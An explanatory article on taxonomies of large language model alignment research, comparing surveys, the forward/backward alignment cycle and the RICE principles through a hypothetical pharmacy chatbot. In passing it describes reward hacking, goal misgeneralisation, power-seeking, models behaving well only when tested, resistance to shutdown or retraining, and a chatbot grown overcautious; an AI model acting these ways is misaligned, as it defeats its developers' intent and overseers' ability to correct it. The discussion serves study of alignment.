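# How academic surveys classify research on aligning large language models

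## What does a taxonomy of alignment research classify?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The field was tiny until the 2010s. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey by Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), reports that output grew from fewer than 20 papers a year to over 400. Researchers have proposed many taxonomies, or schemes for dividing this work into named categories. The taxonomies differ partly because they use different definitions of alignment and partly because they classify different kinds of things.

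### Language models and the meaning of "aligned"

Most recent alignment research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next word. In finetuning, developers continue training it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. An algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model strays too far from its starting point. Shen and colleagues explain that without this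 penalty, the model may learn to produce gibberish that scores well.

Researchers agree less on what would make the finished model aligned. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, counts a system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, adopt this definition, call it intent alignment, and take the person to be the model's developer. Shen and colleagues find Christiano's definition too general, since almost every AI model tries to do what its creators want, and define alignment as a match between a system's objectives and human values. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in the survey *AI Alignment*, require behaviour in line with both intentions and values, and concede that no definition is universally accepted.

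A chatbot that obeys its developer by spreading false rumours has intent alignment, but it is misaligned under a definition that mentions human values. Anwar and colleagues accept that alignment can make a system more dangerous if the developer wants that. They would not call it an alignment failure if a model tried to give a correct diagnosis but lacked the skill, whereas a definition framed around behaviour doesn't settle whether it is one. Research on fairness, or on whose values a model should reflect, is clearly alignment research if alignment is defined by values, but its status is doubtful if alignment is defined by intent.

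A few terms recur in nearly every taxonomy. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers want. It fails if, for example, raters like confident answers and the reward model comes to score confidence above accuracy. Inner alignment is the match between that objective and what the trained system pursues. It fails if a model learns to please its raters when the objective was to help them. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a boat-racing game in which an AI player got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Ji and colleagues cite the video game CoinRun, where agents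 that were supposed to collect a coin kept running to the end of the level after testers had moved it.

Moving the coin is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in training and in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the simpler example of a robot that learned to clean offices and is then put to work on a factory floor. Scalable oversight covers ways of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a hard question before a human judge. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. For example, researchers have traced how a model identifies the task it should perform to a small number of its internal components.

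### Surveys, problem agendas and agenda lists

An academic survey reviews a research literature for other researchers and organises it under headings. Ji and colleagues wrote theirs to be comprehensive and friendly to beginners, so they had good reason to give a heading to any line of work with many papers.

A problem agenda is organized around what researchers do not yet know how to do. Anwar and colleagues pose 18 challenges and more than 200 questions, each roughly the size of a dissertation. They review enough related work under each challenge that the document can serve as a survey, but they say that they do not survey any area comprehensively and that their list is not exhaustive. They deliberately left out agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent, so a subject's absence from their list is not evidence that nobody works on it.

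Agenda lists come from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and organisations concerned with severe harm from advanced AI. They catalogue current research agendas, usually in a forum post or on a website. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, arranges about 800 links. A research agenda is a line of work that spans many papers and often several organisations. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, an agenda is held together by similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about its leaders and collaborators. The review's entries often include a theory of change, an account of how the work would reduce risk if it succeeded, which surveys seldom require.

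### The thing sorted and the question that sorts it

Every taxonomy has a unit of classification, the kind of thing it sorts: a method, a problem, a property that designers want, or a research agenda. It also has a dividing principle, the question that separates its categories, such as "at what stage is this done?" Authors often leave this principle unstated. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a forum post by a postdoctoral researcher, is more explicit than most that its categories follow research areas, not threat models or stages in a model's life.

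Five papers that Ji and colleagues discuss show how much depends on the principle. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues formally defined when a reward can be hacked. Gao and colleagues reported in 2023 that more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, the best strategies in a standard mathematical model of decision-making tend to seek power. Perez and colleagues found that language models had a significant tendency to suggest power-seeking behaviour in response to prompts, and that RLHF strengthened this tendency. Di Langosco and colleagues wrote the fifth paper, the CoinRun study.

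| Paper | Sorted by method | Sorted by problem |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Theory | Reward hacking |
| Gao and colleagues | Experiment | Reward hacking |
| Turner and colleagues | Theory | Power-seeking |
| Perez and colleagues | Experiment | Power-seeking |
| Di Langosco and colleagues | Experiment | Goal misgeneralisation |

No two papers that share a group in one column share a group in the other. Neither column is the correct one. Someone asking how worried to be about power-seeking wants the proof and the experiment together, while a mathematician looking for results to extend would rather have the two theory papers together. For much the same reason, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) regroups its 2025 list of agendas by the problem each might help to solve. 24 of them fall under a single problem, the difficulty of specifying human values.

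By two long-standing tests, a classification should give every item a place, and only one. A scheme can pass the first easily by including a category for everything else. The second is harder to pass, particularly for alignment research. Ji and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, that produces a detailed and harmful answer. The answer alone does not show whether the fault is misgeneralisation or reward hacking. It is misgeneralisation if the people who scored the chatbot's training answers would have marked this one down, and reward hacking if they tended to reward detail.

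The split between outer and inner alignment has the same weakness. Shen and colleagues illustrate inner alignment with a game-playing system that exploits a loophole to satisfy its objective while violating the spirit of the game. Amodei and colleagues treat that sort of loophole as a sign that the designer wrote the wrong objective, which would make it an outer alignment failure. Shen and colleagues also discuss specification gaming under outer alignment, though they warn against treating the two categories as a strict dichotomy. Ji and colleagues report complaints that the two terms mean different things to different people.

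Overlap between categories does little harm when readers use a taxonomy to look things up, since they can find the same paper under either heading. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) assigned each piece of work to one cluster, but the 2025 edition lets people and work appear in several places, so its compilers seem to have accepted overlap. It is a real problem for counting, because the total for each category then depends on how readily someone files borderline papers under more than one heading. Omission is worse for both uses, because readers who could spot a duplicate have no way of noticing work that has no heading.

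### The schemes of 2016 to 2021

Much of the vocabulary in later surveys comes from three earlier schemes. One of these, by Amodei and colleagues, covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They classified accidents by where in the process things went wrong, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example.

The designers may have written down the wrong objective, so that a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect) or covers a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). In other cases, the designers can recognise the right behaviour but can't check it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. For example, the robot must learn to bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones without asking about every object. The learning can also go wrong when the objective is right. The robot may experiment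 by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration), or it may face conditions that differ from its training, such as a factory floor (distribution shift).

The five categories classify problems, some of which had received little research. Amodei and colleagues found a sizeable literature on exploration and distribution shift but much less on side effects and reward hacking, so half of their taxonomy was more a proposal for research than a description of it. The principle also excludes deliberate misuse, because a fault has to originate in the design process, and they set aside privacy, security and fairness as worthwhile but separate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems to a real-world case each and looks for aspects of the case that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

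Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used fewer and broader categories. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, divides problems into specification and robustness. A problem is one of specification if the reward the agent sees differs from the designers' hidden measure of performance, and one of robustness if the two match but the agent still fails. In 2018 Ortega and Maini added a third category, assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains the three categories using a robot vacuum cleaner. A vacuum that punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again has a specification problem, and one that breaks a vase because its training included no vases has a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the machine and switch it off.

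Specification and robustness cover ways a system can go wrong, while the third heading, assurance, covers people's ability to notice and intervene, so a badly specified vacuum may also be one that nobody can inspect. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a Georgetown University policy centre, uses the same headings but defines assurance more narrowly, as the ease with which operators can analyse and understand a system. Anwar and colleagues define it more broadly, as any means of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned.

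In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues divided the field by how researchers might respond to hazards. Robustness research helps models withstand hazards from rare events or attackers. Monitoring identifies hazards by detecting anomalies, hidden backdoors and unexpected capabilities. Alignment steers models towards human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety addresses dangers in a model's surroundings, for instance by using machine learning to patch insecure code. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts this wider scope with the 2016 scheme's focus on alignment and robustness.

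The categories overlap here too. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the gaming of imperfect objectives as an alignment problem, but they recommend advances in robustness and monitoring as the key to reducing it. They place honesty under monitoring because honest outputs help human overseers, while Shen and colleagues make it one of the goals of outer alignment.

Later papers kept many of these headings. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reuses all four from 2021. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) still presents specification, robustness, scalable oversight and safe exploration as the classical framing of AI safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes monitoring central to its defences. Surveys of language models have kept scalable oversight most consistently, and those by Ji, Shen and Anwar, each with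 their colleagues, all have a heading for it. Ji and colleagues also keep distribution shift and assurance, as parts of a repeating cycle of training and checking. None of the three surveys has a heading for safe exploration, probably because a language model learns mostly from existing text rather than by trial and error in a physical environment.

Some terms have stayed in use but changed in meaning. Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" for cases where people could judge a robot's behaviour, but not often enough. Ji and colleagues use it for systems whose behaviour human evaluators may be unable to judge at all. The meaning of "alignment" has changed more. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues made it one of four branches of safety, alongside robustness, whereas in 2023 Ji and colleagues made robustness one of the objectives of alignment. A paper on defending a model against adversarial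 inputs therefore counts as alignment research in the 2023 scheme but not in the 2021 one.

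## How does the split into forward and backward alignment work?

Ji and colleagues divide alignment research into two parts. In forward alignment, developers train AI systems to meet a set of requirements. In backward alignment, people check and govern those systems and use the results to revise the requirements.

The survey's four lead authors work at Peking University. They put the first version online in October 2023 and promised to keep updating it. The sixth version appeared in April 2025, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published the survey online that November as *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*. The split seems to have changed little across the revisions. In the 2023 abstract, Ji and colleagues described forward and backward alignment as a recurrent process, in which backward alignment supplies updated objectives for the next round. They later cut that sentence from the abstract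 but still describe the cycle in the body of the survey. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) cites the 2025 preprint for the terms "forward alignment" and "backward alignment".

### The alignment cycle

The process begins with alignment requirements, which specify the properties developers want, the settings in which they want them, and how to measure each one. Ji and colleagues draw these properties from four general objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

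In the forward half, developers then train a system to meet the requirements. In the backward half, evaluators test the system in simple and realistic environments, while companies, governments and outside bodies make and enforce rules for its development and use. These tests and monitoring after release may expose faults in the system or gaps in the requirements. The requirements are then revised, and the next round of training uses the new version. Ji and colleagues call this loop the alignment cycle. It repeats until the system is sufficiently aligned, though they set no general threshold for that and expect the standards to need continual reassessment.

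The loop lets developers correct the requirements as well as the system. A one-way process, with training first and an inspection at the end, would be simpler. The inspection could catch a system that fails its requirements, but it would help much less if the requirements were wrong, because a system may satisfy all of them and still do harm that nobody thought to rule out.

### The four pillars

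Each half has two parts, which Ji and colleagues call pillars.

| Pillar | Half | Takes as given | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Forward | An input and the system's behaviour in response | How should people give feedback on this behaviour, and how should training use it? |
| Learning under distribution shift | Forward | A system that is aligned on its training inputs | Will it stay aligned when the inputs change? |
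| Assurance | Backward | A system, finished or still in training | How well aligned is it? |
| Governance | Backward | Test results that cannot settle the matter alone | What rules should developers follow, and who should enforce them? |

Ji and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two forward pillars by whether the input stays fixed. They don't describe assurance and governance that way, so the "takes as given" entries for these two are an interpretation of how they describe the work.

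Learning from feedback includes RLHF, the method in which people compare a model's answers. Feedback can also be a correct label, a numerical score or a demonstration by an expert. Comparisons are quick to make, but they don't show how much better one option is than another. Ji and colleagues borrow an example from Casper and colleagues in which one action always yields a value of 1, while another yields 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the other 60%. The second is worth 4 on average, but the first gives the better result in 60% of comparisons, so a system that learns from comparisons may come to favour the first. This problem belongs under feedback because it would arise even if the system faced the same situation every time. Scalable oversight also belongs there, because the difficulty is in giving good feedback.

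In discussing distribution shift, Ji and colleagues focus on whether a system still follows human intentions and values in new conditions, and much less on whether it keeps its skills. One possible failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns the wrong goal. This may go unnoticed during training, because the wrong goal can produce the same behaviour as the right one until the inputs change. Another is auto-induced distribution shift, in which a system changes its own inputs to earn more reward, as a recommender does if it shapes its users' tastes. Researchers can respond by changing the training algorithm to make the system more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, or by widening the training data. Adversarial training, for example, adds inputs designed to make the system fail.

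Assurance covers safety evaluations, interpretability, red teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) and checks on whether a system respects human values. Ji and colleagues add governance because, they argue, assurance doesn't account for the complexities of the real world and so can't provide full confidence. Governance includes government regulation, the internal rules of AI laboratories and audits by third parties. Open problems in governance include how countries should coordinate and whether developers should release highly capable models for anyone to download.

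### One chatbot, two turns of the cycle

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about non-prescription medicines. The company initially has one requirement, that the chatbot never recommend more than the maximum adult dose, and will check this with 500 test questions.

In the first round of training, the chatbot learns from feedback. Pharmacists compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the chatbot on their preferences. The developers also guard against distribution shift by adding misspelt and rambling questions to the training data, because customers don't write like pharmacists.

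The chatbot passes all 500 test questions. Red teamers then find that it will recommend a double dose to anyone who claims to be a nurse. The test and the red teaming are both assurance. Under the company's own rules, a chatbot with this kind of fault can only be released as a trial in ten shops, with a pharmacist reading every conversation. This restriction is governance. During the trial, the pharmacists notice that the chatbot recommends adult doses to some customers who are asking on behalf of a child.

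The chatbot broke its requirement when customers claimed to be nurses. It met the requirement in the cases involving children, since no answer exceeded the adult maximum, but the requirement was inadequate. The company therefore rewrites it so that the dose limit holds whatever profession a customer claims, and the chatbot must ask about age before it names a dose. The company also writes 200 more test questions about children.

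In the second round, pharmacists compare answers to questions about children, and the developers add the red team's prompts to the training data. The chatbot passes the old and new tests, but evaluators find that it has become overcautious and now asks customers their age before telling them when the shop opens. The company adds a requirement that the chatbot ask for a customer's age only when the answer depends on it, and a third round begins.

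In this example, the backward half supplies the tasks for the next round of training, as well as approving or rejecting the finished chatbot. When pharmacists compare answers about children, they give the chatbot new feedback and expose it to new inputs at the same time, so a paper about that exercise could reasonably go under either forward pillar.

### The case against outer and inner alignment

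Ji and colleagues wanted a practical scheme, in which each pillar corresponds to specific practices at specific stages of a system's life. They also wanted it to be concrete, with pillars that point to particular research directions rather than general themes, and up to date, with room for the latest developments and some emphasis on them.

Ji and colleagues offer this split as an improvement on the division into outer and inner alignment, which had become popular after 2019. Shen and colleagues, at Tianjin University, used the older division in a survey published the same year as theirs. Ji and colleagues complain that people understand the terms "outer" and "inner" differently. They also cite a 2022 argument by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, that the division creates unnecessary difficulties by singling out problems that nobody has to solve to succeed. The pharmacy, for example,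 might end up with a reliable chatbot without writing down an objective that captures good advice perfectly and then getting the chatbot to adopt exactly that objective.

Other researchers had tried to fix the division between outer and inner alignment by naming specific causes of failure, such as goal misspecification (the designers set the wrong goal) and goal misgeneralisation. Ji and colleagues instead name the approaches researchers take to these failures. They say that learning from feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment and goal misspecification, and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment and goal misgeneralisation. Assurance and governance have no counterpart in the older scheme.

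This makes some papers much easier to classify. For example, the chatbot's willingness to give supposed nurses a double dose would be an outer alignment failure if the reward model gave high scores to answers that deferred to experts, and an inner one if the pharmacists' preferences were sound but the chatbot learned the wrong lesson from them. Finding out which could take a lot of work, but a paper that puts such prompts into the training data belongs under distribution shift in either case.

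A developer can't tell from the four pillars why a system failed. Ji and colleagues cover causes separately, in an introductory discussion of reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, so this gap mainly affects people who use the four pillars without reading the rest of the survey.

The two schemes also correspond only loosely. A recommender that changes its users' tastes to earn more reward may be following its specification exactly. It would then have an outer alignment problem, yet the survey covers it under distribution shift, the supposed counterpart of inner alignment. Learning from feedback can likewise extend to inner alignment. In a footnote, Ji and colleagues define "behaviour" broadly enough to include a system's internal reasoning, which researchers can examine with interpretability tools. Feedback on that reasoning might correct a system that had learned the wrong goal from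 a good objective.

Adding assurance and governance is probably the more important change. Outer and inner alignment concern whether a system has the right goal, but not how anybody would find out or what should happen if nobody can be sure.

### Where the two halves overlap

Ji and colleagues say that backward alignment takes place before, during and after training, and continues after deployment. They explicitly reject the order that the names suggest, in which forward work comes first and backward work follows. For instance, evaluators can test a half-trained model, and a regulator can restrict what data goes into a model before training starts.

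If timing doesn't separate forward from backward alignment, the distinction must rest on purpose. Forward work changes the system, whereas backward work produces evidence about it, rules for it, and new requirements. This distinction is workable, but it fits poorly with the aim of tying each pillar to specific stages of a system's life, because assurance and governance go on at every stage. A reader who knows when a piece of work was done may not know where to find it in the classification.

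Purpose doesn't settle every case either, because one technique can serve both forward and backward alignment. Red teaming is a form of assurance if evaluators use the resulting prompts to measure how often a model misbehaves. It becomes part of forward alignment once developers train the model on those prompts. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this overlap in another footnote, where they call red teaming a key component of adversarial training and note that interpretability can help people give feedback. They still give each technique one main section, with red teaming and interpretability under assurance and adversarial training under distribution shift. This sensibly avoids repetition, but it places each technique by its most familiar use, so a paper about another use may be hard to find.

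Whole subjects are also split across categories. Ji and colleagues divide cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, between distribution shift and assurance. Its reinforcement learning methods come under distribution shift, because a system trained alone may meet other agents in use, and its game theory comes under assurance. Fairness methods range from cleaning biased data before training to correcting a model afterwards. Work on human values appears in all four pillars, so Ji and colleagues wrote a separate overview to let readers see it as a whole.

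Theory fits the split least well. After introducing the pillars, Ji and colleagues describe a body of theoretical research without assigning it to any of them. It includes conceptual work, such as the argument that intelligent agents with very different goals would seek the same things, including power and their own survival. It also includes mathematical work, such as the off-switch game, a simple model of whether an AI agent would let a person turn it off. Agent foundations, which Anwar and colleagues left out of their list of challenges, is also here, along with Turner and colleagues' proof about power-seeking. The survey places Perez and colleagues' experiment on power-seeking under assurance, as an example of a safety evaluation.

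Ji and colleagues say they discuss theory because it often proposes new directions and provides a foundation for practical and empirical work. On that view, theory comes before the cycle and contributes to every part of it. This fairly describes a proof about agents in general, which doesn't train or test any particular system. But they don't consistently keep theory outside the cycle, since assurance includes formal theories of provable cooperation and ethical behaviour. They place a mathematical paper in the pillars if it concerns how to verify a system, and otherwise in the separate overview.

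Governance raises a different doubt, which is whether all of backward alignment counts as alignment. Ji and colleagues accept that malicious use may not be an alignment failure, since a system that helps a criminal is doing what its user intends. They also place races between companies, which encourage developers to neglect safety, on the boundary of the field. Yet they look to public policy, which falls under governance, to address both problems. They respond that the boundary between alignment and AI safety in general has blurred. Someone who defines alignment by a developer's intentions would probably accept the assurance pillar but regard much of governance as a neighbouring field.

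The scheme also has a gap where the cycle closes. Revising the requirements turns the sequence into a loop, but revision has no pillar of its own. Assurance covers assessing systems, and governance covers making rules about them. A study of how the pharmacy should turn a hundred complaints into a better requirement, or of who should have a say in it, doesn't clearly belong to either. Ji and colleagues discuss related work on combining many people's preferences, but they place it mainly with learning from feedback. They assign revision to backward alignment as a whole, without saying which research would show people how to do it well.

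### Later uses of the terms

Other researchers have adapted the vocabulary to their needs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses it to define the scope of its study, which examines whether seven alignment techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. The paper describes forward alignment as making systems safe mainly through training and design, and backward alignment as monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls that reduce harm even when a system is imperfectly aligned.

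Dung and Mai mostly follow the original split but change its emphasis. Ji and colleagues want the backward half to gather evidence and improve the next round of training. Dung and Mai treat it as protection against whatever training has failed to fix, and they don't include the cycle. Their forward half is also broader. One of their seven techniques is Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, which is more a design choice than a training method. Another, representation engineering, uses interpretability to find the internal patterns that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then alters them to change how the model behaves. Ji and colleagues put interpretability under assurance, but including it among forward techniques makes sense if the halves are divided by purpose, because here researchers use it to change the system.

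Their argument also matters for how much protection the backward half can give. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten will fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Training and checking can also fail together. If the pharmacy had asked the same pharmacists to rate the answers and write every test, both halves of the cycle might have missed the problem with children's doses. Dung and Mai leave safety evaluations and learning under distribution shift out of their analysis, but suggest that these approaches are promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques studied.

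Malomgré and Simoens, of Ghent University, base a proposal on the term "backward alignment". They complain that backward alignment amounts to inspection when it should correct faults. They blame current training methods, which mix the safety objective into the model's general behaviour. In direct preference optimisation, for instance, developers train a model on people's preferences without first building a separate reward model. If an auditor then finds a fault, there is no separate component to repair, so the developers must retrain the model, and they can't reuse the safety work in the next one.

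As a remedy, Malomgré and Simoens propose learning a reward model from examples of expert behaviour, separately from any system that will use it, and then maintaining it like software. Automated red teams search the model for flaws. Other programs direct the search towards areas that the red teams have missed, and a further step groups similar flaws so that human experts don't have to review each one. The experts correct the reward model, automated checks look for new faults, and a person approves the result. Malomgré and Simoens call this Active Backward Alignment. They illustrate it in a toy three-dimensional world, where an audit finds a region that the reward model has scored wrongly and a patch corrects it. So far, they have only sketched how it would work for language models.

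Malomgré and Simoens keep the original terms but change their meaning somewhat. At one point they define backward alignment as ensuring safety through governance. This omits the revision of requirements, which already made backward alignment more than inspection in the original definition. Their complaint has some merit, because in the original cycle a revised requirement affects the model only through another round of training. But in the scheme of Ji and colleagues, a reward model is a tool for learning from feedback, so repairing one would ordinarily count as forward alignment. Active Backward Alignment instead assigns that repair to the people who do the checking.

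## What do the RICE principles add?

Ji and colleagues use the four pillars to sort research by what people do, and the RICE principles to sort it by what it is meant to achieve. The principles are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, in no particular order, and an aligned system should have all four. Ji and colleagues describe them as intermediate objectives that serve the end goal of a system that behaves in line with human intentions and values.

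### The four principles

The examples in this table use the imaginary pharmacy chatbot again.

| Principle | Definition | Behaviour that meets it | Behaviour that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Reliable operation in varied conditions and under attack | The chatbot refuses to recommend a double dose, however a customer words the request | It recommends a double dose to anyone who claims to be a nurse |
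| Interpretability | Decisions that people can understand, and truthful reasoning with nothing concealed | It recommends a tablet because of the price, and gives that as the reason | It favours the chain's own brand, but gives price as the reason |
| Controllability | Human direction, and human intervention when needed | It stops recommending a cough syrup as soon as a pharmacist tells it to | It keeps recommending the syrup |
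| Ethicality | Respect for society's norms and values | It answers equally fully whatever the customer's name | It gives shorter answers to customers with foreign names |

Some of the principles are broader than their names suggest. Robustness applies to a system's objective as well as its skills, so goal misgeneralisation is a failure of robustness. Controllability includes scalable oversight during training and corrigibility, meaning that a system doesn't resist when people shut it down or change its objective. Ethicality covers bias and harm to individuals, as well as the way developers combine many people's preferences, since a method that ignores minorities can build unfairness into the system.

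Ethicality is the hardest of the four to specify. Ji and colleagues define it as a commitment to universally acknowledged norms and values, yet they also cite the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern society has no unified standard of values. They reply that some values recur across cultures. In one study they cite, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz used questionnaires in 20 countries to identify ten values that people recognise everywhere. But Ji and colleagues warn that such studies reflect their time and may not hold for all periods and cultures. Even if all ten values were universal, the pharmacy couldn't use them alone to decide whether its chatbot should discuss emergency contraception with a 15-year-old.

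### Which research serves which principle

Ji and colleagues connect the principles to the pillars in a table of 24 research directions and methods. A filled circle marks a primary objective and an empty circle marks a secondary one, and a row can have several of each.

RLHF, for example, has controllability and ethicality as primary objectives and robustness as a secondary one, probably because people's comparisons steer the system's behaviour and can convey moral judgements as well as tastes. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, has controllability as its primary objective and interpretability as a secondary one. It gives the judge some control over systems whose work would be too hard to check unaided, and the arguments may reveal some of their reasoning. Red teaming has robustness and ethicality as primary objectives and controllability as a secondary one. Red teamers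 test whether a model stays reliable under attack, and often try to make it produce something harmful.

The five governance rows (governments, industry, third parties, international governance and open-source governance) all have all four principles as primary objectives. This is defensible, because a government or an auditor can demand almost anything of a developer, but identical marks don't show how an audit differs in purpose from a treaty, or which principle either would serve best. Part of the problem is that most of these rows cover the people who make or enforce rules, while most rows elsewhere cover methods. Separate rows for different kinds of rule could have shown, for example, that a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down mainly serves controllability, while a ban on discrimination in lending mainly serves ethicality.

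The five governance rows also distort any count of the marks, so it makes sense to leave them out. Two more rows cover preference modelling and general methods of policy learning, which Ji and colleagues treat as background to the other techniques. Excluding all seven rows leaves 17.

| Principle | Rows with it as a primary objective | Rows with it as a secondary objective |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6 | 5 |
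| Interpretability | 1 | 5 |
| Controllability | 7 | 4 |
| Ethicality | 7 | 2 |

Controllability has seven rows and interpretability has one. Including governance would raise the counts to twelve and six, so controllability would have twice as many rows as interpretability instead of seven times as many. Neither comparison measures how much research each principle attracts, because the counts depend heavily on how finely Ji and colleagues divided each subject. Interpretability is a large field but has only one row, while scalable oversight has five.

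In the forward half of the scheme, the principles largely repeat the pillars, so a reader who knows a method's pillar can guess most of its marks. All six of the remaining methods for learning from feedback have controllability as a primary objective and none has robustness, while the reverse is true of all five methods for learning under distribution shift. Ethicality is the exception because it distinguishes methods within the same pillar. It separates RLHF from debate, and it separates cooperative training, which prepares systems to work with other agents, from most other work on distribution shift.

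The principles add more within assurance. Evaluations of extreme risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people or seek power, mainly serve controllability, while evaluations of social concerns such as bias mainly serve ethicality. The pillars group both under assurance because both are tests, but a company worried about discrimination and a government worried about losing control of AI would want different parts of the assurance literature.

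### Asimov, FATE and "helpful, honest and harmless"

Ji and colleagues compare RICE with several earlier lists of principles. They describe the laws of robotics, published by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov in 1942, as perhaps the first exploration of how people and machines could live together. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless that would break either of the other laws. Ji and colleagues take from him the ideas that robots should benefit people and that this is difficult to achieve.

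A more recent list, FATE, stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The survey that proposes RICE says FATE describes high-level qualities that AI systems should have in a society shared with people, while RICE takes the standpoint of those who design and govern the systems and must decide what steps to take. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the RICE principles are also high-level qualities, and the survey describes the steps in its pillars instead.

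The two lists also share much of their content. Transparency is close to interpretability, and ethicality includes fairness between groups. Only accountability has no clear counterpart in RICE. It depends on whether someone has to answer for what a system does, so it belongs more to companies and institutions than to the system itself. Ji and colleagues cover such questions under governance.

Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ji and colleagues regard this standard as a narrow definition of safety and say that RICE expands on it, notably by adding controllability and robustness. Robustness is useful because a chatbot that is harmless in ordinary conversation may not stay harmless when someone tries to manipulate it. Controllability matters too, since a developer may need to correct a system that seemed helpful, honest and harmless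 when it was released.

RICE has no obvious place for helpfulness, though honesty fits under interpretability and harmlessness under ethicality. A chatbot that told every customer to ask a pharmacist could come close to satisfying all four principles, but it would still be misaligned under the survey's overall definition because the company intended it to answer questions. The four principles therefore can't replace that definition.

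### Is interpretability a property or a tool?

Ji and colleagues use "interpretability" for both a property of systems and a group of techniques. When they announced their survey on the forum LessWrong, they gave interpretability as their example of assurance, the pillar for checking how well aligned a system is. Of the 17 rows counted above, only interpretability research has interpretability as a primary objective.

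The interpretability principle covers both a system's honesty and people's ability to understand its inner workings. Honesty seems to be a property of an aligned system. A chatbot that gives price as the reason for a recommendation it based on brand is misleading customers. People's ability to understand the network's inner workings, however, depends partly on the tools available. If researchers invented a better tool, a chatbot could become more interpretable without any change to it or its behaviour.

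If a system always acted as people intended and respected their values, it would be aligned by the survey's own definition, even if nobody could explain how it worked. People would, however, have less reason to trust it. Interpretability in this second sense is therefore better understood as a means of checking alignment. Ji and colleagues still have a good reason to want it, because tests of behaviour can miss deception. A system might behave well because it is aligned or because it is being tested, and looking inside may be the only way to tell. Treating interpretability as a means of checking is consistent with their description of the principles as intermediate objectives, but not with their statement that an aligned system should possess all four.

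### When controllability and ethicality conflict

The RICE principles are not ranked, so they don't specify which should take priority when two of them conflict. Suppose the manager of the pharmacy chain orders the chatbot to tell customers that a recalled cough syrup is safe. If the chatbot obeys, it fails on ethicality, but if it refuses, it arguably fails on controllability, because a human can no longer direct its behaviour. Asimov ranked his laws, and a robot that followed them would refuse the order.

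A narrower reading of controllability removes part of the conflict. In their longer definition, Ji and colleagues emphasise oversight, intervention and error correction more than obedience to every order. A chatbot could refuse to lie about the syrup and still let people switch it off or retrain it. This is probably the most sensible reading, but it doesn't help if the manager responds by retraining the chatbot to say that the syrup is safe. The chatbot would then have to either violate controllability even in the narrow sense or accept retraining that would lead it to endanger customers. Any remaining protection would have to come from people with authority over the manager, such as regulators.

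The problem affects lists of principles in general. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that applying a general principle to a particular case takes judgement, especially when principles conflict or the facts are unclear. Razeghi's main examples are standards such as "helpful, honest and harmless", but the argument applies equally to RICE.

Razeghi draws on a study by Buyl and colleagues of the preference data that developers use for alignment. They separated cases where the relevant principles all favoured the same answer from cases where the principles conflicted and cases where none was decisive. A large share of the data fell into the last two groups, so the people or models labelling it had to use their own discretion. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when the principles all favoured the same answer. Buyl and colleagues also measured how often one principle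 took priority over another, which varied between datasets and between annotators. Two developers could therefore adopt the same principles and train their models to prioritise them differently.

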